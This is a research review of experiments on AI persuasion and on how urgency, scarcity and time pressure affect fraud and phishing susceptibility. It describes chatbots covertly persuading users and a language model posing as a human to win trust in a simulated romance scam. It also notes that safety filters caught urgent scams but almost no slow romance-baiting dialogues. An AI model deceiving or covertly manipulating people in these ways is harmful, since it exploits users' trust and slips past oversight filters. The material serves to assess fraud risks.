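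However, "about as well as a very good human" is a high standard. The slowed AI still moved opinions roughly twice as far as ordinary members of the public did, and few criminals employ people as persuasive as champion debaters. But the chat interface didn't allow pasting, so the human persuaders had to type every message during the conversation. Working scammers often paste from prepared scripts, so in text conversations they may already have some of the speed that the debaters lacked.

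It is also unclear whether the number of claims matters much to fraud. Someone forming an opinion on a government policy can weigh a dozen facts, but a caller who demands money needs the target to accept perhaps two claims, about who is calling and what will happen if the target doesn't pay. An experiment on policy opinions wouldn't show whether a model is unusually good or bad at making those two claims believable.

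### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that long contact with an AI system can produce surprisingly little persuasion. They built their own chatbot, with web search and the other usual features, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group kept the same chatbot. The second group used a version that, for eight weeks, covertly argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

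The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Although participants used the chatbot for eight weeks, most spent very little time with its argument about basic income. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the site. Even then, 40% never encountered it. When the chatbot did mention basic income, the relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

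The chatbot's limited openings to make its argument only partly explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as people whose habits gave it few, but their views shifted no more. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably a weak form of persuasion.

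Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose chats had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those whose chats had offered one in the last seven days. The effect may therefore fade quickly, but these figures are only suggestive because the groups depend on what participants chose to talk about after the experiment began.

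Long contact can still be harmful when the persuader is a fraudster. A covertly biased assistant has to remain useful while it waits for the topic it is biased about to come up. Someone running a fake romance has no other business with the target and can bring up money whenever the moment seems right. A phone scammer doesn't have to wait either, because the call itself creates the opportunity.

Participants in the experiment's covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although the researchers had designed the chatbot to avoid suspicion. This finding does apply to slow fraud, because an attack that lasts for weeks gives the target many chances to notice something wrong. An attacker who needs only ten minutes avoids most of those chances.

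### Repeated contact and trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, cites recent findings that AI output persuades people more when they have spent more time with the system and talked to it about more personal things. The experts describe the evidence from outside the laboratory as limited. Most of the experiments in their summary table are also brief. The longest time the table gives is 30 minutes, for a study in which a model tried to make people introduce errors into their work. People who choose to spend longer with a chatbot may also have trusted it more from the start, so a link between time and persuasion in ordinary use wouldn't show that the time caused the persuasion.

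*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for research that follows persuasion over time, and several projects have since begun to do this. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults. Each person discussed one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) with one model once a week for four weeks, for ten exchanges each time. After every session, they rated how far the conversation had changed their opinion and divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity.

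The Talk2AI data are useful for studying how a person's responses change from week to week, but they can't show that repeated contact with AI causes any change. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so there is no comparison group that only took the surveys over the four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the dataset includes only those who completed all four sessions, and people who found the chats tiresome or unconvincing probably left early. The opinion changes are self-reported, and the donation is hypothetical.

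*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) has a better design for isolating repetition. In one trial, 2,028 people began a four-week course of 21 sessions with an AI. In a second, 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered a final survey a month later. Judging by the numbers, this is probably the month-long trial of attachment and well-being that Gausen describes. If so, it can show how repeated contact affects people's relationship with an AI, but not whether they would do what it asked.

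*Tailored to you* (2026) examined an outcome closer to what a fraudster would want. In the study, 992 people asked a model for advice daily for five days. Those whose model drew on past conversations or an initial survey differed from the other participants in their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. Because everyone had five sessions, the comparison shows the effect of personalisation but not of repetition.

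Some evidence also suggests that repetition weakens AI persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a model and human persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz with rewards. The model was more persuasive overall, but its influence declined over repeated interactions, while the humans' influence did not. Quiz players may have learned to discount the model's confident tone, though a quiz is poor evidence of how persuasion works in a friendship.

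### A week of simulated romance-baiting

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports the experiment that most resembles a slow fraud. It studies romance-baiting, a slow investment fraud that begins with an emotional bond, romantic or platonic. The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each, for a week. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was a language model that posed as a human, made small typing errors and waited a few minutes before replying. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

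The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partner. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. Few other experiments measure a real action after long contact.

The study is also very small. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished, so the percentages correspond to about ten people and about four people. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners had neither the experience nor the desperate circumstances of real scam workers, many of whom are victims of trafficking. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, whereas most targets of a real scam never answer the first message.

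The experiment's biggest gap on time horizons is that no volunteers received the request on the first day. Some would presumably have installed a free app for a friendly stranger after ten minutes. The experiment shows that an AI can do better than briefly trained humans over a week, but without a group that had only brief contact, it doesn't show whether the AI needed the whole week.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, which is repetitive text work that a model could take over. Senior staff handled the last stage, when the target hands over the money. Insiders described this stage as short, decisive and too important to leave to automation. These accounts count against the strong form of the claim, which requires AI to add more to fast attacks than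 to slow ones, although the slow fraud they describe also ends with a brief period of pressure.

A test of safety filters supports the same conclusion. On invented dialogues, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which were short and full of urgent threats, but only 2% of the romance-baiting dialogues. Those 2% were false alarms triggered by innocent remarks. If filters like this were in general use, they would be less likely to catch a model's slow friendliness than an ultimatum. But the result is specific to Llama Guard 3, since OpenAI's and Google's tools flagged none of the tax scams.

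### How quickly the effects fade

How powerful AI persuasion appears depends heavily on how long after the conversation it is measured. In the 2025 political experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from their experiments with debaters and canvassers, a median of ten months after the conversation. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

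Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their 53 participants judged how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, and then discussed some of them with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgements. The judgements shifted, and the shift was still there two weeks later among the 47 participants who returned. Teng and colleagues suggest that it may have grown, but the change between the two measurements could easily be due to chance. The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues say further analysis ruled this out as the explanation, but a larger study would be more convincing.

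| Experiment | Delay | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teng and colleagues, more lenient moral judgements | Two weeks | 0.5 points on a nine-point scale | 0.7 points |
| Velez and colleagues, a separate test on views of social media | Three weeks | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o on politics | One month | Set at 100% | 36% to 42% |
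| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI on policy | Median of ten months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), humans on policy | Median of ten months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The topics and measures differ too much to draw a single curve through these results. An older test by OpenAI suggests faster fading. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the effect of conversations with the model's voice version on political opinions was only 0.8% a week later. But a brief conversation can also have a lasting effect. In an experiment included in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, three exchanges with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect persisted at a two-month follow-up.

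Whether fading matters depends on when the person acts. If a campaign wants votes in ten months, the relevant figure is 1.9 points, unless it talks to people again. For a caller who wants a money transfer within the hour, it is the immediate effect. A slow fraudster is somewhere in between, because they can renew the target's trust every day. Low persistence in an opinion study is therefore reassuring about elections, but it is very weak evidence about whether people can be talked into making payments.

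### From opinions to a single act

In a fundraising experiment from their 2026 work on experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The conversations had a median length of ten minutes, and afterwards participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the ratio between total donations was smaller because people in the comparison group donated too.

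About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave this time, though the charity kept the first donations.

What leads people to donate or sign a petition may also differ from what changes their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used conversations with AI models to encourage people in the UK to sign real petitions, for example on nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. After conversations that averaged seven minutes, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

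The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on so few data points. A correlation of 0.05 from 15 cases is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.5, so opinion scores could still help predict action.

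The results for individual strategies make the difference more plausible. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The effect on opinions came mainly from people who hadn't supported the cause, while the effect on signing came mainly from people who already did. A bank customer who hears from a scam caller that a thief is emptying their account may be in a similar position to those supporters. They already want to protect their money, so the caller only has to mislead them about who is calling and get them to act.

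These results strengthen the second half of the weak claim, that existing scores may not predict success at getting a quick act. They also support Akbulut and colleagues' finding of a gap between beliefs and money. But the experiments still differ from the threat model. None of the eight strategies used a deadline or claimed scarcity. The petitions and the charity were genuine, so a participant who stopped to look them up would have found nothing wrong. And with only a signature or a few pence at stake, many people would reasonably not bother to check.

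Opinion studies are most informative about an irreversible act when the person's considered view is the main obstacle. Someone who distrusts cryptocurrency has to change their mind before investing their savings in it, and a model that can shift opinions by 13 points in a quarter of an hour might help change it. But an average shift doesn't show how many people would change their minds enough to act. In the contests with experts, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. These figures would matter more to a fraudster than the average, but agreeing with a policy is much easier than sending money.

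Opinion studies are least informative when the target already holds the relevant beliefs and the manipulator only needs them to act before checking. In those cases, a small shift in opinion doesn't show that the target is safe, and even a large one doesn't show that they would have acted without, for example, calling their bank first. Longer or weekly conversations would not solve this problem, because the studies would still not measure whether people check before they act.

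## Laboratory research on urgency, scarcity and time limits

The strong form of the claim about test horizons holds only if urgency raises compliance, which the AI experiments did not test. Psychologists and marketing researchers have compared hurried and unhurried decisions for decades, mostly with written messages and no AI. Some experiments impose a real time limit on participants, while others only add an urgency cue to the message. A result from one kind may not hold for the other.

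### Why a short window might change a decision

Research on online fraud mostly explains the effects of haste with two related theories. The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, distinguishes a central route, where people weigh a message's content against what they already know, from a peripheral route, where they rely on surface features such as a familiar logo. The heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes rules of thumb from careful analysis. In this model, people stop thinking once they feel confident enough for the decision at hand, even if they have only used a rule of thumb.

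Both theories predict that a time limit will make people rely more on surface cues. This should help a fraudulent email that has the right logo but a strange web address, but not one that looks wrong at a glance. The effect of an urgency cue is harder to predict. It may hurry readers, but it also signals that something important is at stake, which could make them want more confidence before they act. Urgency cues could therefore lead to more careful reading or less, and both results would fit the theories equally well, so experiments on these cues are a poor test of them.

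There is also little direct evidence that these theories explain fraud. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, screened 6,835 articles and kept 17 that dealt in any depth with how victims process information. All 17 associated quick, intuitive processing with falling for fraud, but only three included data on that link. Even strong evidence for the link wouldn't show that deadlines make people process messages this way.

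A separate theory of how people detect deception suggests that a deadline could backfire. It divides detection into four steps: noticing something odd, suspecting deceit, testing the suspicion and reaching an overall judgement. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment by Stefano Grazioli in which 80 business students examined a trading website. Skill at testing a suspicion strongly separated the students who detected deception from those who didn't. A deadline may take away the time people need to test a suspicion, but it may also be what they notice as odd.

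Evidence-accumulation models describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy more exactly. In the best-known one, the drift-diffusion model, a person deciding whether a message is genuine takes in noisy evidence moment by moment. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the right answer at an average rate *v*, with random fluctuations of size *s*. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold, *a* on one side or −*a* on the other. The chance of a correct decision, *P*, and the average time it takes, *T*, are

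*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*/*s*²))

*T* = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

Someone in a hurry accepts a lower threshold. If *v* and *s* are both 1, lowering the threshold *a* from 1 to 0.5 cuts average decision time by about 70%, from 0.76 to 0.23, and reduces accuracy from 88% to 73%.

How much haste lowers accuracy depends on how strong the evidence is. With *v* at 3, the same change lowers accuracy only from 99.8% to 95%, and with *v* at 0.1 it lowers it from 55% to just over 52%. A deadline should therefore add most to frauds of middling quality. It should add little to a crude scam, which people recognise almost at once, or to a near-perfect forgery, which they can't recognise however long they look.

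The model also predicts that haste makes people trust more frauds and reject more genuine messages, unless they start out closer to one answer. Someone expecting a call from their bank starts closer to "genuine", and a lower threshold makes them more likely to settle on it. Someone who has just read a warning about scams starts closer to "fraud", so they may quickly refuse when given a deadline.

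These accounts concern the time people need to judge well, but researchers who study scarcity regard the shortage itself as persuasive. Scarcity is one of six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised. One explanation for its effect is that people assume things in short supply are probably good. Another is that people dislike losing an option, either because they expect to regret it or because they resent a restriction on their freedom.

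Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, point out that a time-limited offer doesn't make the product scarce, since anyone who buys before the deadline gets it. They therefore explain the offer's effect mainly by anticipated regret. This explanation also fits fraud better than scarcity does, because a caller who demands payment of an invented debt threatens a loss rather than offering anything desirable. But insisting on an immediate answer can backfire, because some people resent losing the freedom to think it over and will refuse for that reason.

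Researchers disagree about whether scarcity makes people think less. In *A meta-analysis on the effects of product scarcity*, Ladeira, Lim and colleagues (2023) describe Cialdini's view that scarcity excites people and so makes them respond thoughtlessly. They contrast this with work by Laura Brannon and Timothy Brock, who argue that scarcity makes people attend more closely to whatever is relevant to the decision. More attention would hurt a fraudster whose message is unconvincing when examined closely.

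### Experiments with time limits

Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to rate 36 emails, half of them genuine, on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that they had only five minutes for the whole set, or about eight seconds per email. The rest worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes.

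The time limit made people slightly worse at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. Their average d′, a measure on which 0 means guessing, was 1.19 without the limit and 1.00 with it. For someone with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to about 72% and 69% correct, or roughly one extra mistake in 36 emails. Without the limit, participants had a 76% chance of rating a random phishing email as more suspicious than a random genuine one, compared with 73% with the limit.

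The difference in d′ is about 0.3 standard deviations, and the time limit explained about 3% of the variation between people. By comparison, a three-question test of whether people resist an intuitive wrong answer explained about 9% among those who took it. Jones and colleagues call the effect of time modest and suggest that a stricter limit might have a larger one. They don't report whether the task stopped after five minutes, so part of the effect may come from the instruction to hurry.

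Jones and colleagues set out to improve on an earlier experiment by Zheng Yan and Hamide Gozu, which had a similar result. Students who answered at first glance identified fewer fraudulent emails than students who read carefully. But all the emails were phishing, so a student who called every email fraudulent would have had a perfect score. The careful readers may have been more suspicious rather than better at telling fraudulent emails from real ones.

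Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, tested whether the effect depends on what the fraudster promises or threatens. They recruited 170 people in China through WeChat, most of them undergraduates, to judge eight genuine and eight fraudulent short scenarios. In each group of eight, four scenarios offered a gain, such as an unexpected windfall, and four threatened a loss. For 85 participants, the page moved on automatically after the average time the other 85 had taken on the same question, rounded up. For example, a question that took 36 seconds on average had a 40-second limit.

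People did worse under the time limit, even though it was gentle. Lyu and colleagues report d′ scores of 2.49 without the limit and 1.70 with it. These appear to be sums over the two types of fraud. If so, the averages are about 1.25 and 0.85, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Someone with no bias toward either answer would then be correct roughly 73% of the time without the limit and 66% with it. The limit significantly impaired judgement of the loss scenarios but had no significant effect on judgement of the gain scenarios.

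Lyu and colleagues suggest that an offer of unexpected money is such a strong warning sign that people notice it even in a hurry, while a threatened loss takes more thought to see through. The drift-diffusion model predicts this difference between strong and moderate evidence. The difference matters for the threat model because calls about an unpaid debt and an emptied bank account both threaten a loss.

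Some weaknesses in the experiment make this result less secure. The time limits came from the other group's times, so that group must have gone first, and the paper doesn't mention random assignment. The group with the limit also read that missing answers could affect their payment, so they faced a small threat as well as time pressure. Each person judged only four scenarios of each kind, which makes the individual scores rough. The test for a difference between gains and losses gave a *p*-value of 0.026, which is not strong evidence from so few scenarios.

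A larger problem with both studies is that they treat a lower d′ as greater susceptibility to fraud, but d′ also falls when people reject genuine messages. Deleting a real email from the bank lowers the score just as trusting a fake one does, but it doesn't lose the customer any money. Neither paper reports how the time limit affected each kind of error. The results are therefore good evidence that time pressure makes people worse at telling genuine messages from fraudulent ones, but weaker evidence that it makes them more likely to be defrauded.

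Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Dong Hanchen in which people under time pressure were more willing to transfer money in a simulated fraud. This outcome is closer to real harm and a better measure of compliance, although a simulated transfer involves no actual loss.

### Divided attention

People may also judge messages badly because they are busy with something else. Nasser, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, had 50 Australian students work at two screens for 15 minutes. The students directed simulated trains on one screen, with seven seconds to decide on each, and sorted emails as trustworthy or suspicious on the other. The number of train lines they controlled rose from two to four as they worked.

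Controlling more trains did not make the students worse at detecting phishing. Their scores tended to improve slightly instead (*p* = 0.06). This is a weak null result because the sample was small and the load always increased from light to heavy, so practice with the emails could have hidden any harm. The students also worked through the emails at their own pace, so they could spend more time on each one when the trains became demanding.

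Other experiments did find that a second task does harm. Lawson (2025), in *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing*, reports research by Milena Head's team at McMaster University, in which people became significantly worse at spotting suspicious messages when they were also busy with tasks such as data analysis. In a doctoral thesis, Jones (2016) found that a verbal task alongside the emails could reduce accuracy. (The thesis also reports the effect of time pressure, but probably from the same experiment as the 2019 paper, so it isn't a separate confirmation.)

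The type of second task may explain the difference, because a verbal task competes with reading more directly than a task involving trains on a screen. If so, a caller who keeps talking might impair a target's judgement without mentioning any deadline, though these experiments used written messages, not calls.

People may also be poor at spotting fraud even without time pressure. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) examined how the number of emails people had to handle and the rarity of phishing among them affected performance. Both could influence how people classified the emails, but phishing detection was close to chance in every experiment, and participants were overconfident about it. If people can barely recognise a fraudulent email without a time limit, adding one can't make them much worse, and their safety depends on checking with the supposed sender.

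### Experiments with urgency cues

The most direct test of urgent wording found no sign that it makes people less suspicious. In *Unrealistic Promises and Urgent Wording Differently Affect Suspicion of Phishing*, Tornblad, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) had students play the part of a fictional university student and judge whether each of 24 emails was phishing, as half of them were. The emails also varied in whether they mentioned a gain or a loss, the amount (5, 50 or 5,000 dollars), and whether they demanded a response within 48 hours or less. The researchers excluded people who answered too quickly, answered too slowly or skipped questions, which left 353 participants. They split the data randomly in half and ran each analysis twice.

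Tornblad and colleagues expected urgency to make people more suspicious of phishing emails, since both experts and novices know that such emails often use it. Urgency made no detectable difference in either half of the data. (The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.056 for the second half, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.66.) Urgency did increase suspicion of genuine emails in both halves. Participants were also more suspicious of phishing emails that offered a gain than of ones that threatened a loss, which supports Lyu and colleagues' view that a windfall is the more obvious warning sign.

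This is at most weak evidence against the idea that urgency works by stopping people from thinking, because participants could hardly tell phishing emails from genuine ones. They labelled about 37% of the phishing emails as phishing, and 33% to 34% of the genuine ones. The study also used only one email for each combination of features, so the phishing comparison was between six urgent emails and six others that differed in sender, subject and story. Those differences could hide an effect of urgency in either direction, and one or two unusual emails could explain why participants were more suspicious of urgent genuine emails.

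CybSafe's *Testing individual differences in phishing vulnerability within an integrated, information processing model*, a summary of research on people who had received a real phishing email, reports that urgency cues stimulated more processing but may have drawn attention away from the signs of fraud. Someone who reads carefully about an account that closes tonight may be thinking about the account and not about who sent the email. That would reconcile Cialdini's claim that scarcity leads to bad decisions with Brannon and Brock's claim that it increases attention. This is only one interpretation, because the researchers didn't randomly vary the urgency of the email.

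Some experiments find that urgency makes people more likely to respond. Lyu and colleagues cite one by Wang and colleagues, in which time constraints in fraudulent messages had this effect on college students. An urgency cue also led to worse choices in DeDonno and Demaree's card game. *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* (2023) reports that how well persuasion techniques work in phishing depends on how they combine with the context of the email. For example, a deadline is ordinary in a password reset but strange in a survey.

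The results may be mixed partly because suspicion and response are different outcomes. Many people put an email aside, meaning to deal with it later, and never do. An urgency cue gives them a reason not to postpone, so it could get more of them to act without making any of them less suspicious. An experiment that requires an answer to every email can't detect this effect, because participants can't postpone. Records of what employees do with simulated phishing emails at work can detect it, because employees are free to do nothing.

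### Scarcity, from the cookie jar to the countdown

In the best-known experiment on scarcity, Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole (1975) asked students to rate a cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two. The students found the cookie more desirable when there were only two. They rated it higher still when the experimenters replaced a jar of ten with a jar of two, particularly if they were told that other participants had wanted the cookies. The experiment supports the idea that people value things more when they are scarce, and more still when they have just seen the supply shrink. It involved no deadline, and it doesn't show that scarcity leads to worse decisions, since preferring a popular cookie is harmless.

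Later studies have mostly found a small effect in the same direction. A 1991 meta-analysis by Michael Lynn found a correlation of 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value. Results differed widely between studies, and he had too little data to explain why. Two recent meta-analyses, by Barton and colleagues and by Ladeira and colleagues, cover far more experiments, with some overlap. The table shows their pooled effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

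| | Barton and colleagues | Ladeira and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles and effect sizes | 74 articles, 416 effects | 37 articles, 335 effects |
| Outcome | Purchase intentions (193 of the effects) | Purchase decisions, including desirability and value |
| All scarcity | 0.31 (0.25 to 0.37) | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.32) |
| Limited time | 0.34 (0.16 to 0.53) | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.50) |
| High demand | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) | 0.55 (0.44 to 0.66) |
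| Restricted supply | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.51) | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) |

An effect of 0.34 means there is about a 59% chance that a person who saw a time-limited offer would be keener to buy than a person who saw the same offer without the limit. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. Ladeira and colleagues found that limited time and limited quantity both increased a product's appeal, and that their effects did not differ significantly from each other. Their abstract lists urgency as a feature that made no difference, which refers to this comparison but could be misread as saying that urgency had no effect.

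The two analyses agree on the overall size of the effect but not on what strengthens it. Barton and colleagues found no significant difference between high demand and restricted supply, though the effect of supply was slightly larger. Ladeira and colleagues found that demand had almost three times the effect of supply. Ladeira's team classified experiments differently and included only peer-reviewed journal articles, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the results for demand and supply differ too much between these two reviews of the same literature to be a sound basis for predictions about fraud.

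The moderators for time limits lead to conflicting predictions. Barton and colleagues put the effect of limited time at 0.63 for purchases that people care about and 0.20 for trivial ones, and at 0.32 for products bought for pleasure but 0.02 (−0.26 to 0.29) for practical ones. A message about a locked bank account is important and practical, so these figures would support either a large effect or none. Each of the extreme estimates also rests on fewer than ten effects. Scarcity can also reduce a product's appeal. Ladeira and colleagues found a small negative effect for short-lived luxuries and a larger one (−0.22) for products that aren't seasonal.

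Publication bias doesn't seem to explain the average effect. In Barton and colleagues' data, unpublished dissertations show about the same effect as journal articles (0.35 and 0.31). If studies that found no effect had gone unpublished, the dissertations would normally show a smaller one. A more serious limitation is that 178 of the 193 effects on purchase intentions come from hypothetical situations, and people can state an intention to buy without spending any money. The 15 effects from real situations average 0.35, but the confidence interval is wide (0.10 to 0.61).

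Countdown timers in online shops are the closest commercial equivalent of a scammer's deadline, but neither meta-analysis has a separate category for them. Both count them as limited-time offers, along with happy hours, seasonal drinks and sales that end on Sunday. A clock counting down the last five minutes might put more pressure on people than a date in small print, or it might look more like a trick, and a pooled effect can't show which. The averages also don't separate true deadlines from invented ones, although shoppers who have seen a timer restart have good reason to ignore the next one.

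### From the laboratory to a real fraud

The participants in the phishing experiments were much younger than many victims of fraud. Their average age was 19 in the study by Jones and colleagues, and 20 in the studies by Nasser and colleagues and by Tornblad and colleagues. The age difference matters less if haste affects people of all ages in the same way, and Barton and colleagues found no relationship between a sample's average age and the effect of scarcity. But most of their data also came from students, so they had little chance of finding one. The size of these effects in people of 70 is still largely unknown.

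Telling people that they are being tested probably distorts the results more than the choice of participants does. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they are looking for phishing will be more suspicious than usual. Half of the emails in their experiment were also fraudulent, a far higher share than in a real inbox, and Sarno and Neider's evidence suggests that this difference can itself change how people classify emails. People looking for fraud also treat "respond by midnight" as a clue, when they would otherwise take it as information about when to respond. These experiments therefore probably understate how well urgent wording works on people who suspect nothing.

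The low stakes, also a problem in the Google DeepMind study, could bias the results in either direction. People who fear losing their savings might panic and comply, or they might be far more careful than students working through a list of emails for course credit.

The time limits are also too short to represent a deadline like that of a caller who demands payment within the hour. Eight seconds per email restricts how closely someone can read, but an hour is enough time to notice a strange web address or a weak story. The caller's deadline matters mainly if it prevents the target from checking the story, and none of these phishing experiments measured checking.

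An invented example shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose that 28% of people believe a fraudulent message when they have time and 31% believe it when they don't, which is about the difference that Jones and colleagues found. Suppose also that half of those who believe it would ring their bank before paying, and that the call always exposes the fraud. Without a deadline, 14% of people lose money. A deadline that only impairs judgement raises this to 15.5%, and one that also stops all the calls raises it to 31%. The experiments estimate the first increase but provide almost no evidence about the second, which depends on how many people would have checked and how many of them a deadline would deter.

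## Phishing click rates and times to click

In a phishing simulation, an organisation sends its own staff a harmless imitation of a phishing message and records what they do. Unlike participants in most laboratory experiments on urgency, the staff are free to ignore the message or ask a colleague about it. Click records are therefore a good way to check whether urgency makes people comply.

### What a phishing simulation records

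The organisation, or a company it hires, writes the email and gives each recipient a unique link. When someone clicks a link, a server records whose link it was and when they clicked. The link leads either to a page that explains the exercise or to an imitation login page, which shows whether the person enters a username and password. Many organisations also give staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. A simulation can record four acts: opening the email, clicking the link, entering credentials and reporting the email.

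Opening is the hardest of these to measure. The usual method uses a tiny image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the server when it displays the email. Some programs block such images, and others fetch them before anyone opens the email. Automatic security scanners can also follow links, which produces clicks that no person made. Someone who reads the email and decides not to click usually leaves no record, so researchers can't tell them apart from someone who was on holiday and never saw it.

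After a click, the attacker usually still needs a password, a code or a payment, so click rates overstate how many people would hand something over. But an attacker who wants to get into an organisation may need only one person to do so.

### Verizon's click rates

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), has the largest recent collection of phishing simulation results. The median click rate was 1.4% across 8,395 email campaigns and about 2% across 35 campaigns that used text messages or phone calls. The data are from October 2024 to November 2025, according to the report's executive summary.

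Verizon describes the phone-based rate as 40% higher but notes that it comes from a small number of campaigns. Few companies run such simulations, and those that do may differ from the rest. The comparison is a reason to collect more data on phones, but it isn't strong evidence that phones are more dangerous than email.

The median is taken across campaigns, so half of the email campaigns had click rates above 1.4%. Even at that rate, an attacker who emails many people will probably get a click. If 100 people each have an independent 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is about 76%.

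### Fast clicks and pressured clicks

Articles about phishing often also give a time to click, but the figures differ. DomainTools' *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), a security company's short summary of Verizon's report, gives the median time to fall for a phishing email as 49 seconds. Verizon itself gives it as under 60 seconds.

Verizon's *Social Engineering* (2024), a chapter of the 2024 edition of its report, gives a median time of 21 seconds from opening an email to clicking its link, and a median of 28 seconds more for people who enter their details. The matching chapter of the 2026 edition gives no time to click. Verizon's *Summary of Findings* (2024) dates the accompanying reporting figures to exercises in 2023, so the times probably also describe behavior in 2023.

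The 49 seconds is the sum of the two medians, which isn't necessarily the median total time. Suppose three people take 10, 20 and 60 seconds to click, and then 30, 50 and 10 seconds to enter their details. The two medians are 20 and 30 seconds, which sum to 50, but the median total is 70 seconds. Some people click but enter nothing, so the 21-second and 28-second medians may also describe different groups.

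These medians describe only people who clicked. At a click rate of 1.4%, an email to 1,000 people produces 14 clickers, and the median leaves out the other 986. Some of them may have decided in five seconds that the email was fake, and others may have hesitated for two minutes. Without their times, we can't tell whether people who decide quickly are more likely to click than people who decide slowly.

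A median of 21 seconds is also not especially fast. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read about 80 words in that time, which is a short email. Participants without a time limit in the experiment by Jones and colleagues spent about as long on each email, averaging 17 to 25 seconds. Habit could easily produce the same median without any deadline.

The measurement also starts when the person opens the email. If a deadline works mainly by stopping people from putting a message off, it will shorten the time between delivery and opening or raise the number of people who respond. It may not change the time from opening to click.

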